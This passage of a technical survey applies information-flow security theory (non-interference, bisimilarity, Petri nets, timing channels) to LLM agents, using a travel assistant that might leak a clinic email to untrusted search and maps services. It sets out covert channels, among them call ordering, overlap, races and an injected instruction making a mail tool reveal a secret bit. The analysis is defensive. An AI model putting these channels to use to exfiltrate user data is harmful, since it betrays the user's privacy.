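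Horne and Mauw demonstrated the attack with a modified reader and passport. ICAO confirmed that an attacker could learn that somebody had recently passed through a check, although the personal data on the chip would stay secret. The attack works only while the session with the reader stays open. The newer passport protocol, PACE (unrelated to the agent proposal of the same name), has a similar weakness, and more than 150 countries issue passports that use one of these two protocols. Horne and Mauw know of few, if any, other widely deployed protocols in which finding a flaw required checking bisimilarity, so the stricter check may seldom make a practical difference.

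### A leak that weak bisimilarity accepts

Weak bisimilarity can also be too generous. Gorrieri (2023), in *Distributed Non-Interference*, gives this example:

$$C = h.(a.D + a.b.0) + a.D \qquad\qquad D = \tau.b.0 + c.0$$

For the travel assistant, let $h$ be reading the clinic email, $a$ a search request, $b$ a maps request, and $c$ accepting a follow-up question from the search company. Before the assistant reads the email, it can only search and then enter state $D$, where it will accept a follow-up question until it silently moves on to maps. After reading the email, it can also search and then move on to maps without being able to accept a follow-up question.

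Weak bisimilarity treats the assistant before and after $h$ as equivalent. Suppose the assistant that has read the email does a search and is then ready only for maps. The assistant that hasn't read it can reach the same position by searching, entering $D$, and taking the silent step. On the way, it passes through a state where $c$ is still possible. Branching bisimilarity does not allow this, because it also requires the states before and after each extra silent step to match, so it distinguishes the two assistants and exposes the leak.

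The leak matters only if an observer can tell whether the assistant never accepted follow-up questions or stopped accepting them a moment ago. A company that only records requests can't tell the difference. Esposito and colleagues describe systems that can undo their steps, which make the difference easier to exploit. If two systems must match each other's backward steps as well as their forward ones, weak bisimilarity becomes branching bisimilarity. Their example is a health database that hides from users whether it has passed their records to a machine-learning system. It passes the weak check, but leaks once it can reverse its transactions. An agent harness that rolls back failed steps could leak in the same way.

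A stricter equivalence does not make up for a weaker property. *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (2025) reports that BSNNI (the weaker property) with branching bisimilarity (the stricter equivalence) accepts some systems that SBNDC with weak bisimilarity rejects, and vice versa.

### When secure parts form an insecure whole

McCullough showed in 1988 that two systems can each satisfy non-deducibility and yet be insecure when connected, as Cassez and colleagues recount. For example, suppose a planner and a mail reader can send each other private messages at any time. At some point, each publicly announces whether the number of private messages it has sent and received is odd or even.

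Each is secure alone because, whatever private messages it receives, it may or may not send one more, so either announcement remains possible. When they are connected, every message between them adds one to both totals. So if the planner also receives private messages from the user, the announcements differ exactly when the user has sent an odd number.

The usual response is to prove a stronger property that still holds when systems are connected. McCullough proposed one called restrictiveness, which is closely related to the unwinding proofs of the 1980s. SBNDC is another. Focardi and Gorrieri proved that if two processes satisfy SBNDC, so does the system formed by running them side by side and letting them communicate, a guarantee that BNDC doesn't give. This is a good reason to use SBNDC even though it unnecessarily rejects some systems, such as the economising assistant.

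Some ways of combining processes don't preserve even SBNDC. Esposito and colleagues point out that choice can break all the properties they study. The process $\text{search}.0$ is secure because it performs no high actions, and $\text{read}.0$ is secure because it performs no low actions. But an agent that chooses between them is the cancelling assistant, which is insecure.

### When an implementation settles a choice

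A design often leaves some choices to the programmer. Suppose a design allows the assistant to call search and maps in either order, whether or not it has read the email. This design passes all four checks. A programmer could implement it with a program that normally calls search first, but calls maps first after reading the email. Every run of this program follows the design, but the program is the reordering assistant, which fails all four checks. Turning an abstract design into a concrete program is called refinement, and the refinement problem is that a program can be insecure even when its design is secure and the program is proven to do only what the design allows.

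In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study the problem in operating systems that run several threads at once. In their main example, threads send messages to each other's queues. In the design, a permitted message joins the queue if there is room. One implementation also notifies the sender when the queue is full, so the receiver can signal to the sender by filling or emptying it. It also adds one to a counter of attempted sends before checking whether the send is permitted, and subtracts one if it isn't. Another thread can read the counter before the subtraction. An ordinary refinement proof can still succeed for this implementation because the queues contain the right messages.

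Sun and colleagues solve this by requiring each step of the program either to correspond to a particular step of the design by the same thread or to leave every thread's view unchanged. The temporary change to the counter does neither, so the proof fails. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle and applied the method to ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs in separate partitions. They found that two covert channels already known in the single-core standard also exist in the multicore one. They then proved a corrected version secure, and found that the extra work was small compared with an ordinary refinement proof.

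The method works partly because its conditions require all possible outcomes of an action from a given state to look alike to each observer, which leaves the programmer few visible choices. If one planning action could produce either order of calls, the design would fail these conditions before anyone implemented it. An older property, lazy security, similarly requires everything the low observer sees to be deterministic. Focardi and Gorrieri consider this too restrictive because it rejects some systems that have no high actions. For example, an assistant that never opens the mailbox would fail lazy security if it sometimes followed a search with a maps request and sometimes with a weather request.

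That objection is fair for a system whose random choices are known to be independent of secrets. Sun and colleagues make such an assumption about scheduling, and they leave timing out of what threads can observe. The assumption may not hold for an LLM agent, because the email may affect which call the model makes first, so the stricter rule is safer for agents.

### When a tool adapts to what it sees

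Adapting its replies to earlier requests does not help an untrusted tool extract secrets from a deterministic assistant that passes the check for every fixed sequence of replies. The first request is the same whatever the secret is, so the tool's first reply is the same too. The second request is then also the same, and so on to the end of the run.

Random choices cause a problem when a tool on the private side can see them. Wittbold and Johnson found an example in 1990 that Cassez and colleagues set out in detail, and it also works with the travel assistant. Suppose the assistant tries to hide its habits by tossing a coin, $k$, and calling search first if $k=0$ or maps first if $k=1$. It sends the result to a mail tool, which can reply with $x=1$ to swap the order or $x=0$ to keep it. The companies then see the order $k \oplus x$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they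 are equal.

Either order is compatible with either answer from the mail tool, so the assistant satisfies non-deducibility. But a mail tool that knows the secret bit $s$ can answer $x = k \oplus s$. The companies then see

$$k \oplus x = k \oplus k \oplus s = s.$$

The order of the calls now reveals the secret, even though the coin was fair. The mail tool's developer might have planned this, or an injected instruction in an email might cause it.

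*An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) explains that non-deducibility misses the attack because it ignores what the observer may know about other parties' strategies. Wittbold and Johnson proposed non-deducibility on strategies instead. A strategy determines each high action from everything High has seen so far, and the low observer's set of possible views must be the same for every strategy. The assistant can meet this requirement by tossing the coin after the mail tool has answered.

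According to Cassez and colleagues, the two definitions coincide in asynchronous models, where the observer may not know how many actions High has taken. They differ when all parties share a clock. BNDC belongs to the asynchronous tradition and already lets High be adaptive, since $Q$ can be any process.

### The cost of checking

The time and memory needed for a check depend on the number of states, $n$, and the number of transitions, $m$. Every known method for solving a PSPACE-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. An EXPSPACE-complete problem is harder and can require exponential memory.

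| Check on a finite system | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trace equivalence | PSPACE-complete | Focardi and Gorrieri |
| Weak bisimilarity | $O(n^2 m \log n)$ | Esposito and colleagues |
| Branching bisimilarity | $O(m \log n)$ | Esposito and colleagues |
| Non-deducibility, shared clock | PSPACE-complete | Cassez and colleagues |
| Non-deducibility on strategies, shared clock | EXPSPACE-complete | Cassez and colleagues |
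| Restrictiveness, shared clock | Polynomial | Cassez and colleagues |

Stricter checks often take less computation. A program that compares traces may have to track every set of states the system could be in, and $n$ states have $2^n$ subsets, whereas checks for bisimilarity and restrictiveness compare states in pairs. BNDC is awkward to check because its definition refers to infinitely many partners. In practice, an analyst can try SBNDC first and examine any failure by hand.

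The larger obstacle is the growth of $n$ itself. Gorrieri notes that if each part of a system has 10 states, $k$ parts running in parallel have $10^k$ combined states. An agent with six such parts has a million states, and one with twelve has a trillion. Checking the parts separately would involve only 60 or 120 states.

Gorrieri proves that checking each part separately is enough to establish a stricter property, based on an equivalence that distinguishes parallel execution from interleaving, but only when the parts do not communicate. An agent and its tools do communicate, so the composition theorem for SBNDC is more useful for them. If every part passes, the whole system passes, but the system may still be secure if a part fails.

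### A finite model of a language model

All these checks need a model small enough to explore, and a language model's prompt can contain more different texts than any program could list. One shortcut is to assume that the language model may send any request at any time. This seems cautious, but it makes the check worthless. Consider

$$X = \text{read}.X + \text{search}.X + \text{maps}.X.$$

This agent passes even SBNDC, because the same requests are possible before and after each reading of the email. A real language model chooses among those requests partly based on what it has read, so it can do only what $X$ allows and still reveal the appointment, which is the refinement problem again.

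A sounder approach treats the language model's response as an unknown function of its prompt and some random bits, and requires the proof to hold for every such function. Some functions copy the clinic's address into a query, and others reverse the order of two calls. The proof can therefore succeed only if the harness keeps private text out of any prompt that can affect visible calls, or fixes those calls in advance. The analyst can then ignore the prompts' wording and record only which prompts contain high data, which makes a finite model possible. Such a proof is mostly about the harness and remains valid if the developer replaces the language model.

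*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) models the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools, as a transition system. Each state records the open connections, what each agent knows and what it is allowed to do. Each transition is one protocol operation, such as listing the available tools, calling a tool or reading a file. Every tool and data source has a security label.

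The framework's closest counterpart to non-interference is data confinement. When data moves between trust domains, which are groups of servers under a common policy, the receiving domain must be cleared for the data's label unless someone has explicitly authorised the release. Acharya and Gupta state that a program can decide whether this holds if the numbers of domains and security levels are finite. Their method combines the transition system and the labels in a single automaton. It also needs a finite set of knowledge states, which free text does not provide without further simplification.

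Data confinement is a trace property. Putting the clinic's address in a search query would violate it, but the reordering and cancelling assistants would satisfy it, because neither puts private data in a request. A second property, context isolation, is meant to stop knowledge from one server from influencing the agent's behaviour towards another, but its formula only requires that the knowledge not appear in the input to the other server's tools. The model also treats a tool call as one transition, so it has no state in which a request has been sent and the reply has not arrived.

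Acharya and Gupta have not implemented the framework. They exclude attacks on the language model's reasoning and list security proofs for combinations of tools as an open problem. A proof in their model would show that correctly labelled data never crosses a forbidden boundary. For the proof to apply to a real agent, the harness would also have to label everything the language model writes after reading private data, since a paraphrase of the clinic's email can reveal as much as the original.

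## What interleaving models miss about parallel tool calls

Acharya and Gupta's model has no state in which a tool call is under way, so it can't represent two calls that overlap. The checks in the previous section also miss overlapping calls when an analyst models a whole call as a single action. According to Gorrieri, a system in such a model can pass even a strict check and still reveal a secret through what it does in parallel. For tool calls, modeling the request and the reply as separate events removes most of this problem.

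### Interleaving and true concurrency

Suppose a program has to perform two actions, $a$ and $b$. It may perform them in parallel, written $a \mid b$, or it may pick an order and perform one after the other, written $a.b + b.a$. (Here $a$ on its own is short for $a.0$.)

In an interleaving semantics, each of these two programs can start with either action and must then perform the other. Both therefore have the same transition system, a diamond with four states, so no equivalence on transition systems, not even branching bisimilarity, can distinguish them.

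A truly concurrent semantics preserves the difference. One common model is the Petri net, which consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. A net's state, called its marking, is the number of tokens in each place. The net for $a \mid b$ has two tokens, one for each action, so both transitions can fire at once. The net for $a.b + b.a$ has one token, and whichever transition fires first takes it.

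*Bisimulations and Modal Logics for Higher Dimensional Automata* (Zouari, van Glabbeek and Ziemiański, 2026) studies a geometric version of the same idea. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, the diamond is a filled square, and a run may cross its interior, where both actions are in progress. If they are not independent, the square has only its four edges, and a run has to follow them.

### The argument for true concurrency

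Gorrieri's argument has four premises:

1. A system is secure if its high actions make no difference to what a low observer sees, even when the observer knows how the system is built.
2. A security check must therefore distinguish any two behaviours that the observer can distinguish.
3. An observer of a distributed system may be able to see which actions happen in parallel, which actions depend on which, and how many components are active.
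4. Interleaving semantics discards all of this information.

So a system can leak to such an observer and still pass every interleaving check. The premises about security only spell out what non-interference means, and interleaving semantics provably loses information. Whether the argument applies to an LLM agent therefore depends on what the agent's observers can see.

### Three leaks that interleaving hides

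The main example uses three processes:

$$A = l.A + h.B \qquad\qquad B = l.B \qquad\qquad C = h.B$$

Process $A$ repeats the low action $l$. At some point it may perform the high action $h$, after which it keeps repeating $l$ as $B$. A low observer sees the same endless series of $l$ actions whether or not $h$ happens, so $A$ is secure. It passes SBNDC, the strictest of the four checks in the previous section.

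When $C$ and $B$ run side by side, only $B$ can perform $l$ at first, while $C$ waits for $h$. After $h$, $C$ becomes a second copy of $B$. The transition system of $C \mid B$ has two states, each with an $l$ that leads back to itself, and an $h$ that leads from the first state to the second. This is the transition system of $A$, so $C \mid B$ passes SBNDC too. But the two copies of $B$ can perform $l$ simultaneously, which was impossible before $h$. An observer who sees two simultaneous $l$ actions knows that $h$ has happened.

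A travel assistant can leak in the same way. Let

$$W = \text{search}.W + \text{maps}.W \qquad\qquad R = \text{read}.W$$

In the assistant $R \mid W$, one worker makes search and maps calls, one at a time. Reading the clinic email starts a second worker, perhaps to check travel times to the clinic. A search call and a maps call can then run at the same time. An interleaving model can't distinguish this assistant from one that always has a single worker and in which reading the email has no visible effect.

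Another of the examples is $h.(a \mid b) + a.b + b.a$. If $h$ is *read*, $a$ is *search* and $b$ is *maps*, this describes an assistant that makes its two calls in parallel if it has read the email and in sequence if it hasn't. This is the overlap leak from the mailbox example, with the two cases swapped. In an interleaving model, *search* and *maps* can occur in either order whether or not the assistant has read the email, so the assistant passes all four checks. Yet anyone who can tell that the two calls were independent can infer that the assistant read the email.

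Step bisimilarity exposes both of these assistants, because when one system performs several actions in one step, the other must perform the same actions in one step. But it can miss a difference in causal order. Suppose the assistant makes the calls in parallel if it hasn't read the email, and behaves as $(\text{search} \mid \text{maps}) + \text{search}.\text{maps}$ if it has. In both cases the calls can happen together or in either order, so the two behaviours are step bisimilar. But only an assistant that has read the email can make a maps call that depends on the search. Detecting this requires an equivalence that compares partial orders, which record the events that had to happen before each event. Fully-concurrent bisimilarity, also known as history-preserving bisimilarity, is one such equivalence.

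The last kind of leak concerns the number of active components. In $l.h.0$, the only component stops after $h$, and its token disappears from the Petri net. If the component stays idle forever after $h$, its token remains. Neither version performs any visible action after $h$, but Gorrieri counts the first as insecure because an observer who notices that the component has gone can infer $h$. In an assistant, the first version would be a worker that exits after reading the email, and the second would be a worker that stays idle afterwards.

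### Distributed non-interference

To rule out all three leaks, Gorrieri proposes distributed non-interference (DNI). It has the same form as SBNDC but compares markings of a Petri net. Let $m \setminus H$ be the marking $m$ in a copy of the net without its high transitions. A system satisfies DNI if, for all markings $m_1$ and $m_2$ that it can reach and every high action $h$,

$$m_1 \xrightarrow{h} m_2 \;\Rightarrow\; m_1 \setminus H \approx_p m_2 \setminus H.$$

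The symbol $\approx_p$ stands for branching place bisimilarity, which is built from a relation on places rather than directly on whole states. Two markings can be equivalent only if their tokens can be paired so that the tokens in each pair are on related places. Equivalent markings therefore have the same number of tokens, which is how DNI accounts for the number of components. Like branching bisimilarity, the equivalence also respects the points at which a system makes its choices.

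The check is easy on nets in which every transition takes one token and produces at most one. Such a net represents components that run side by side without communicating. A high action moves or removes one token and leaves the others unchanged. The analyst can pair each of the other tokens with itself, and then only has to compare the place the affected token left with the place it reached.

In $R \mid W$, for example, *read* moves a token from $R$ to $W$. With *read* removed, a token on $R$ is stuck but a token on $W$ still enables a search, so the two places aren't equivalent and the assistant fails DNI. In the single-process example, $h$ moves the token from $A$ to $B$, where $l$ can still occur forever, so $A$ passes. The procedure takes polynomial time because it computes the equivalence between places once and then examines each high transition.

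An agent and its tools communicate, so they need the general DNI check. DNI is decidable in exponential time if the net is bounded, meaning that it has finitely many reachable markings. Whether it is decidable for unbounded nets is an open problem. An agent that can start any number of calls without waiting for replies gives an unbounded net. A harness that limits the number of outstanding calls can keep the net bounded if the rest of the model is finite.

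Decidability also influenced the choice of equivalence. No algorithm can decide fully-concurrent bisimilarity for all finite Petri nets, and it is not known whether one can decide structure-preserving bisimilarity, which also counts components. Place bisimilarity is decidable, but it is strictly finer than structure-preserving bisimilarity on general nets, so a check based on it may reject more systems.

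### What an observer can see

Two requests almost never arrive at exactly the same instant. When calls run in parallel, an observer can see only that one begins before another has ended. Some observers see more of this overlap than others.

| Observer | Two overlapping searches | A search that overlaps a maps call |
|---|---|---|
| The search company alone | Visible in its own log | Not visible |
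| Both companies with merged logs | Visible | Visible, as far as their clocks agree |
| Someone who watches the user's network | Often visible from the timing of packets | Often visible from the timing of packets |

The premise about observers therefore holds for overlap, though not for every observer.

Causal independence is harder to observe because it concerns what could have happened as well as what did. If the maps request arrives before the search company has sent its reply, it can't depend on that reply, but if it arrives afterwards, it might. An observer can therefore sometimes prove that two calls were independent, but can't prove from their order alone that one depended on the other.

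The premise is weakest for the number of components. DNI rejects the process $\text{read}.0$, which reads an email and exits without calling a tool, but accepts a version that reads the email and then stays idle. To exploit the difference, an outside company would need to know which processes are running on the user's computer. It might learn this if each worker kept a connection to the company open until it exited, but the analyst could then include the closing of the connection as a low event in an ordinary model. That is better than counting every component because it rejects a system only when someone can see the change.

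### Requests and replies as separate events

An ordinary interleaving model can detect overlap if it represents the beginning and end of each call. Write $q_s$ and $r_s$ for the search request and reply, and $q_m$ and $r_m$ for the maps request and reply. The assistant that makes its calls in parallel only after reading the email becomes

$$\text{read}.(q_s.r_s \mid q_m.r_m) + q_s.r_s.q_m.r_m + q_m.r_m.q_s.r_s.$$

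There are six possible orders of the four low events, because each request must come before its own reply.

| Order of events | Do the calls overlap? | Possible without reading? | Possible after reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_s\ r_s\ q_m\ r_m$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| $q_m\ r_m\ q_s\ r_s$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| $q_s\ q_m\ r_s\ r_m$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| $q_s\ q_m\ r_m\ r_s$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| $q_m\ q_s\ r_s\ r_m$ | Yes | No | Yes |
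| $q_m\ q_s\ r_m\ r_s$ | Yes | No | Yes |

If a merged log begins with two requests, the assistant must have read the email. Comparing traces is enough to find this leak, so the assistant now fails SNNI, the weakest of the four checks. The earlier model of the same assistant passed SBNDC, the strongest, because its calls had no duration. That choice of events hid the leak, and a stricter equivalence could not have revealed it.

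The same change exposes the assistant with two workers. Until the assistant reads the email, each request must receive a reply before the next goes out. Afterwards, two requests can be outstanding at once.

The model can also represent weaker observers. If the search company sees only its own log, the analyst hides the two maps events. All six orders then look like a search request followed by a search reply. This is correct because the company learns nothing from the overlap.

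Representing the wait for a reply makes the model larger. A worker needs only one state if each call is a single action, but three if it waits for replies: idle, waiting for search and waiting for maps. Six workers that wait have $3^6 = 729$ combined states instead of one, which is still a small number for a computer.

The harness can close this particular leak by always making the two calls in sequence, or always in parallel, whether or not it has read the email. Sequential calls make the user wait longer, but they let the maps request use the search reply, which parallel calls don't.

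### Matching replies to requests

In the early 1990s, some researchers argued that true concurrency was unnecessary because one could always split each action into a beginning and an end and then use interleaving (a debate recounted in Aubert, Horne and Johansen, 2022, *Bisimulations Respecting Duration and Causality for the Non-interleaving Applied π-Calculus*). Van Glabbeek and Vaandrager showed that this doesn't work in general. However many times one splits the actions, the resulting interleaving semantics still lacks some useful properties of a truly concurrent one.

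If a short action begins and ends while a longer one with the same name is running, a model that records only "begin" and "end" doesn't show which action ended first, so it can swap the two ends. Aubert and colleagues give two systems that such a model fails to distinguish, although only one allows an internal communication to begin before every other event and finish after all of them.

For a travel assistant, the confusion could hide a leak. Suppose the assistant sends the same search twice, in case one request fails, and calls maps after one of the replies. If it hasn't read the clinic email, it waits for the reply to the first request. If it has, it waits for the reply to the second. Without a way to identify the calls, both behaviours are

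$$q_s.q_s.(r_s.q_m \mid r_s).$$

Numbering the calls separates them:

$$q_1.q_2.(r_1.q_m \mid r_2) \qquad\qquad q_1.q_2.(r_1 \mid r_2.q_m)$$

An operator who can see both companies' logs could exploit the difference by answering the first request and withholding the second reply. If the maps request arrives anyway, the assistant hasn't read the email.

Start-termination bisimilarity, or ST-bisimilarity, builds this kind of matching into the comparison by pairing each end with its own beginning. Zouari and colleagues describe the visible part of a run with an ST-trace, which marks each beginning with a plus sign and each end with the position of the matching beginning. Two overlapping searches, for example, can produce either of these traces:

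$$s^{+}\,s^{+}\,s^{1}\,s^{2} \qquad\qquad s^{+}\,s^{+}\,s^{2}\,s^{1}$$

In the first trace, the search that began first also ends first, but in the second trace it ends last. Without the numbers, the two traces would be identical.

In OpenAI's interface, a tool call's request and result share an identifier, and a search company knows which request it is answering. An analyst can therefore keep an interleaving model and put the identifier in each event's name, which makes the model as precise as the observer's own log.

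### Duration and causal order

A model that matches the end of each event to its beginning can still miss that one event caused another. ST-bisimilarity records which events are in progress together. If one system begins a new event that is independent of everything still running, the other must be able to do the same. History-preserving bisimilarity is stricter. It divides the recorded events into those the new event depends on and those it is independent of, and the other system must have a matching event that depends on the corresponding events in its own record and is independent of the rest.

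Aubert and colleagues show the effect of this in a privacy problem, comparing a system in which several senders can use a secret key with one in which only a single sender can. A receiver answers one message encrypted with the key, and its encrypted answer looks like every other message on the channel. If there are only a few other messages, the attacker can wait until they have all been sent, deliver a message to the receiver and see whether an answer follows. If the supply of other messages is endless, what looks like an answer could always be one of them, so the two systems are equivalent under both interleaving bisimilarity and ST-bisimilarity. History-preserving bisimilarity still distinguishes them, because only the answer depends on the message that the attacker delivered.

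It isn't obvious that a real attacker could use this difference. Someone who only watches an endless stream of identical messages can't tell which one is an answer. Aubert and colleagues suggest that causal differences matter when the attacker can interfere, for example by flooding a network link to cut a few servers off from the rest. The attacker may then be able to tell how many servers a task needs. Zouari and colleagues mention few tests that could distinguish two ST-bisimilar systems by observation, and the one they cite, by Plotkin and Pratt, involves a team of observers.

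### A tool that controls its replies

An untrusted tool can interfere without cutting a network link. It can choose when to reply and what to say, which lets it run experiments on the agent. For example, if the search company can see the maps traffic, it could delay or change its reply to test whether the maps request depends on it.

| What the search company does | If the maps request is independent of the reply | If the maps request depends on the reply |
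|---|---|---|
| Withholds the reply | The maps request arrives anyway | The maps request doesn't arrive |
| Puts an invented hotel name in the reply | The name doesn't appear in the maps request | The name may appear in the maps request |
| Reports that it found no hotels | The maps request is the same as usual | The maps request may change or disappear |

If the assistant's next call is another search, the company can look for the invented name in its own log and doesn't need the maps traffic.

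If the maps request arrives while the company is withholding its reply, the request didn't need the reply. If no request arrives, the assistant may be waiting for the reply or may only be slow. To judge which is more likely, the company needs some idea of how long the assistant usually takes, which an untimed model leaves out. An invented name that turns up in the maps request is strong evidence that the request depends on the reply, but if the name doesn't appear, the assistant may have preferred a different hotel.

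An interleaving model can capture all of these experiments if it treats each reply as an input whose timing and content the tool chooses. Compare an assistant that doesn't need the search reply with one that does:

$$q_s.(r_s \mid q_m) \qquad\qquad q_s.r_s.q_m$$

Only the first can produce the trace $q_s\ q_m$, so comparing traces reveals the difference that the company finds by withholding its reply. Traces capture the other two experiments only if their events include the text of replies and requests, such as $r_s(\text{no hotels})$. The causal order then shows up as differences between traces, so the analyst doesn't need a truly concurrent equivalence to find them.

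Even this more detailed model misses some causal differences. Suppose one assistant uses a single thread to send the two requests one after the other, in either order, and another uses two independent threads. Their requests follow the patterns $q_s.q_m + q_m.q_s$ and $q_s \mid q_m$, which again have the same transition system. But the two companies can't use the order of the requests to tell these assistants apart either, because they only receive the requests and neither assistant waits for a reply between them.

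A network operator might distinguish the single-threaded assistant from the two-threaded one by blocking the connection to the search company. The single thread could get stuck trying to send its search request and never send the maps request, while the two-threaded assistant would still send it. To cover this observer, the analyst can split the request again, into an attempt to connect and a completed transmission. The negative result about splitting means that no fixed number of splits can replace true concurrency for every system, but here the analyst only has to include every event that a particular observer can see or block.

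### The case for a stricter equivalence

A truly concurrent equivalence may still protect against mistakes in the model. In the privacy problem with the secret key, interleaving bisimilarity didn't detect the difference because all the messages used the same channel. Aubert and colleagues note that giving each process its own channel would fix this. History-preserving bisimilarity detects the difference even if the analyst doesn't do this. It could also help an analyst who forgets to number tool calls or split them.

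Research on security protocols has started to use such equivalences. *Diamonds for Security* (Aubert, Horne and Johansen, 2022) defined a truly concurrent semantics for the applied π-calculus, a language for describing security protocols. This semantics records which process produced each output. Zouari and colleagues credit the paper with showing that finer equivalences of this kind can detect more attacks on privacy protocols. *Unlinkability and History Preserving Bisimilarity* (Aubert, Horne and colleagues, 2026) then applied history-preserving bisimilarity to unlinkability, the property that the electronic passports in the previous section lacked.

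However, a stricter equivalence can also distinguish systems that no relevant observer can tell apart, such as the single-thread and two-thread assistants when the only observers are the two companies. Zouari and colleagues offer a range of equivalences between ST-bisimilarity and the strictest form of history-preserving bisimilarity, and suggest using them to specify the attacker's power more precisely. Each comes with a logic for describing the differences it can detect. One formula, for instance, is true of a system if it has a run in which $a$ finishes before $b$ starts and which could not be rearranged to make them overlap. For the travel assistant, this would mean that the maps call had to wait for the search. Zouari and colleagues leave verification tools to future work.

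### Causality as a way to check ordinary non-interference

Other researchers have used causal models without changing what counts as secure. According to Gorrieri, Busi and Gorrieri looked for two kinds of place in a simple class of Petri nets:

- A causal place has an incoming high transition and an outgoing low one, so a high action can make a low action possible.
- A conflict place has both high and low outgoing transitions, so a high action can take away the token that a low action needs.

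A net satisfies BNDC if it has no such places or can never reach them. The cancelling assistant from the previous section has a conflict place at the start, because reading the email uses up the token that the search needs. An assistant that searches only after reading the email has a causal place between the two actions.

Baldan and Carraro extended this work with a causal characterisation of BNDC for safe nets, in which no place ever holds more than one token. Their method analyses causes and conflicts directly, which can be more efficient than listing every order of events, but it still checks the interleaving property. Their result doesn't cover $C \mid B$, because after $h$ that system has two tokens on the same place. If an analyst modelled whole calls as single actions, a causal method for checking BNDC would miss the overlap leak in the travel assistant, just as the ordinary method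 does.

Bérard and colleagues applied a similar approach to message sequence charts, which draw each participant as a vertical line, called a lifeline, with its events in order from top to bottom and arrows for messages between lifelines. Events on different lifelines are unordered unless a chain of messages connects them. The researchers proved that a property similar to SNNI is undecidable in general for collections of these charts. It becomes decidable if the behaviour is regular, meaning that a finite automaton can describe it, or if the observer sees only local behaviour. The decidable versions are PSPACE-complete, and the procedures never have to construct the interleaved behaviour.

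Making causality part of the definition can also make it too strict. A policy proposed by Baldan and colleagues in 2017 treats causality itself as a flow of information. Gorrieri objects that it would reject $h.l.0 + l.0$, the steady assistant from the previous section. After that assistant reads the email, its search comes causally after a private event, but the observer learns nothing from the search because it is the same whether or not the assistant reads the email. DNI accepts this assistant because it compares what is possible before and after the private event, and doesn't forbid causal links as such.

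### Partial-order models of agents

Two frameworks from 2026 apply partial orders to LLM agents. Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, separates the phase in which the language model produces a workflow from the phase in which the agent carries it out. The framework's basic object is the partially ordered multiset, or pomset, a partially ordered collection of events whose names may repeat. Wang distinguishes the order of events within one parallel branch from the order that communication imposes between branches. The framework also uses step bisimilarity, which would detect that two calls can happen at once. It is meant to provide algebraic laws for agents and workflows, and it doesn't set out a confidentiality requirement.

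*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language for coordinating several agents. A developer, or a language model acting as a planner, writes one global workflow. A program then turns this workflow into a local program for each participant. Bollig and colleagues prove that the local programs follow the global workflow and can't deadlock, and they checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean. A workflow can require that a tool call come causally after a human's approval, and the local programs preserve this order.

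These guarantees don't restrict what a participant learns, and the way the local programs coordinate can reveal a secret. Each choice in a workflow belongs to one participant, which announces the outcome to every other participant involved in either branch. Suppose the assistant chooses between two branches based on whether the mailbox mentions a clinic, and both branches send the same request to an agent run by the search company. In the global workflow, the company receives the same request either way, but in the local programs, the assistant first sends the company's agent a control message containing "true" or "false", which reveals whether the mailbox mentions a clinic.

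The proof of correctness still holds because it removes these control messages before comparing the local programs with the global workflow. This is another case of the refinement problem, in which a secure design has an insecure implementation. In this example, the developer could avoid the leak by making the private choice inside one of the assistant's own actions and moving the shared request outside the branches, so that the assistant has nothing to announce.

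Some announcements are unavoidable. Bollig and colleagues describe a loop in which one participant keeps tossing a coin and another must act once per toss. The second can't know when to stop unless the first tells it. If a private document determined the number of repetitions, no implementation of this workflow could hide that number from the second participant.

The leak through control messages arises only if an untrusted company runs one of the participants. An ordinary tool call appears in the workflow as a single local action, so the tool receives no control messages. But a call that is a single event can't be in progress while something else happens, so the original problem with overlap returns. A developer could instead give each tool its own lifeline and represent the request and the reply as messages. The chart would then show whether the maps request had to wait for the search reply.

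A confidentiality check could compare only the untrusted lifelines in the charts for different mailboxes. The results of Bérard and colleagues suggest that this would be most practical for a search company that sees only its own traffic, because their version of non-interference is decidable for a local observer. Two companies that merge their logs see more than local behaviour, so the analyst would need to keep the workflow regular, for example by limiting the number of calls and treating each message's text as one of a small set of labels.

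## How races and delays carry a secret

Treating a request and its reply as separate events shows when calls overlap. But the models described so far have no clock, and most have no probabilities, so they miss leaks through delays.

### External timing, internal timing and termination

*Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2003) distinguishes two kinds of timing channel by where the observer is. Someone outside the system can measure external timing with a clock, while another program on the same system can detect internal timing. That program needs no clock if there is a race, meaning the result depends on which of two parallel tasks acts first.

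In one example, a public variable starts as true. One thread sets it to false, either at once or after a delay, depending on a secret bit. A second thread waits a moment and then copies the variable. The copy usually matches the secret, although neither thread writes the secret anywhere. An agent could have the same flaw if its harness added the results of parallel calls to the prompt in order of arrival. A slow private task would change that order, which could change the model's next request.

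A termination channel reveals a secret through whether a run finishes at all.

| Channel | What depends on the secret | What the observer needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| External timing | When a request arrives | A clock | The maps request comes two seconds later |
| Internal timing | The order of events, or a value that depends on it | No clock | The maps request overtakes the search request |
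| Termination | Whether an expected request ever arrives | An idea of the longest normal wait | The assistant gets stuck on the clinic email and never calls maps |

Zdancewic and Myers do not count leaks through termination, as is common in the field, because whether a program terminates reveals only about one bit on average. That estimate suits a program that runs once and produces one result. But if an assistant looks up hotel prices one day at a time and gets stuck at the date of the appointment, its last request reveals which of 31 days it was, or about five bits.

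They also concentrate on internal timing, partly because an administrator can check programs before letting them run on a system, and partly because internal channels can usually carry more data. These priorities don't suit an agent with untrusted tools, because the search company is outside the system, has a clock, and may need only one bit.

### A race between search and maps

Suppose the travel assistant runs two tasks in parallel. The first checks the mailbox and then sends a search request. This takes about one second if $s = 0$ and about three seconds if $s = 1$, when there is a clinic email to read. The second sends a maps request after about two seconds. The observer is a company that runs both services and records only the order the requests arrive in.

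If these delays were exact, the search request would come first when $s = 0$ and second when $s = 1$. Real delays vary from run to run, and this variation, or jitter, makes both orders possible for both values of $s$. Let the probabilities be as follows:

| Secret | Search first | Maps first |
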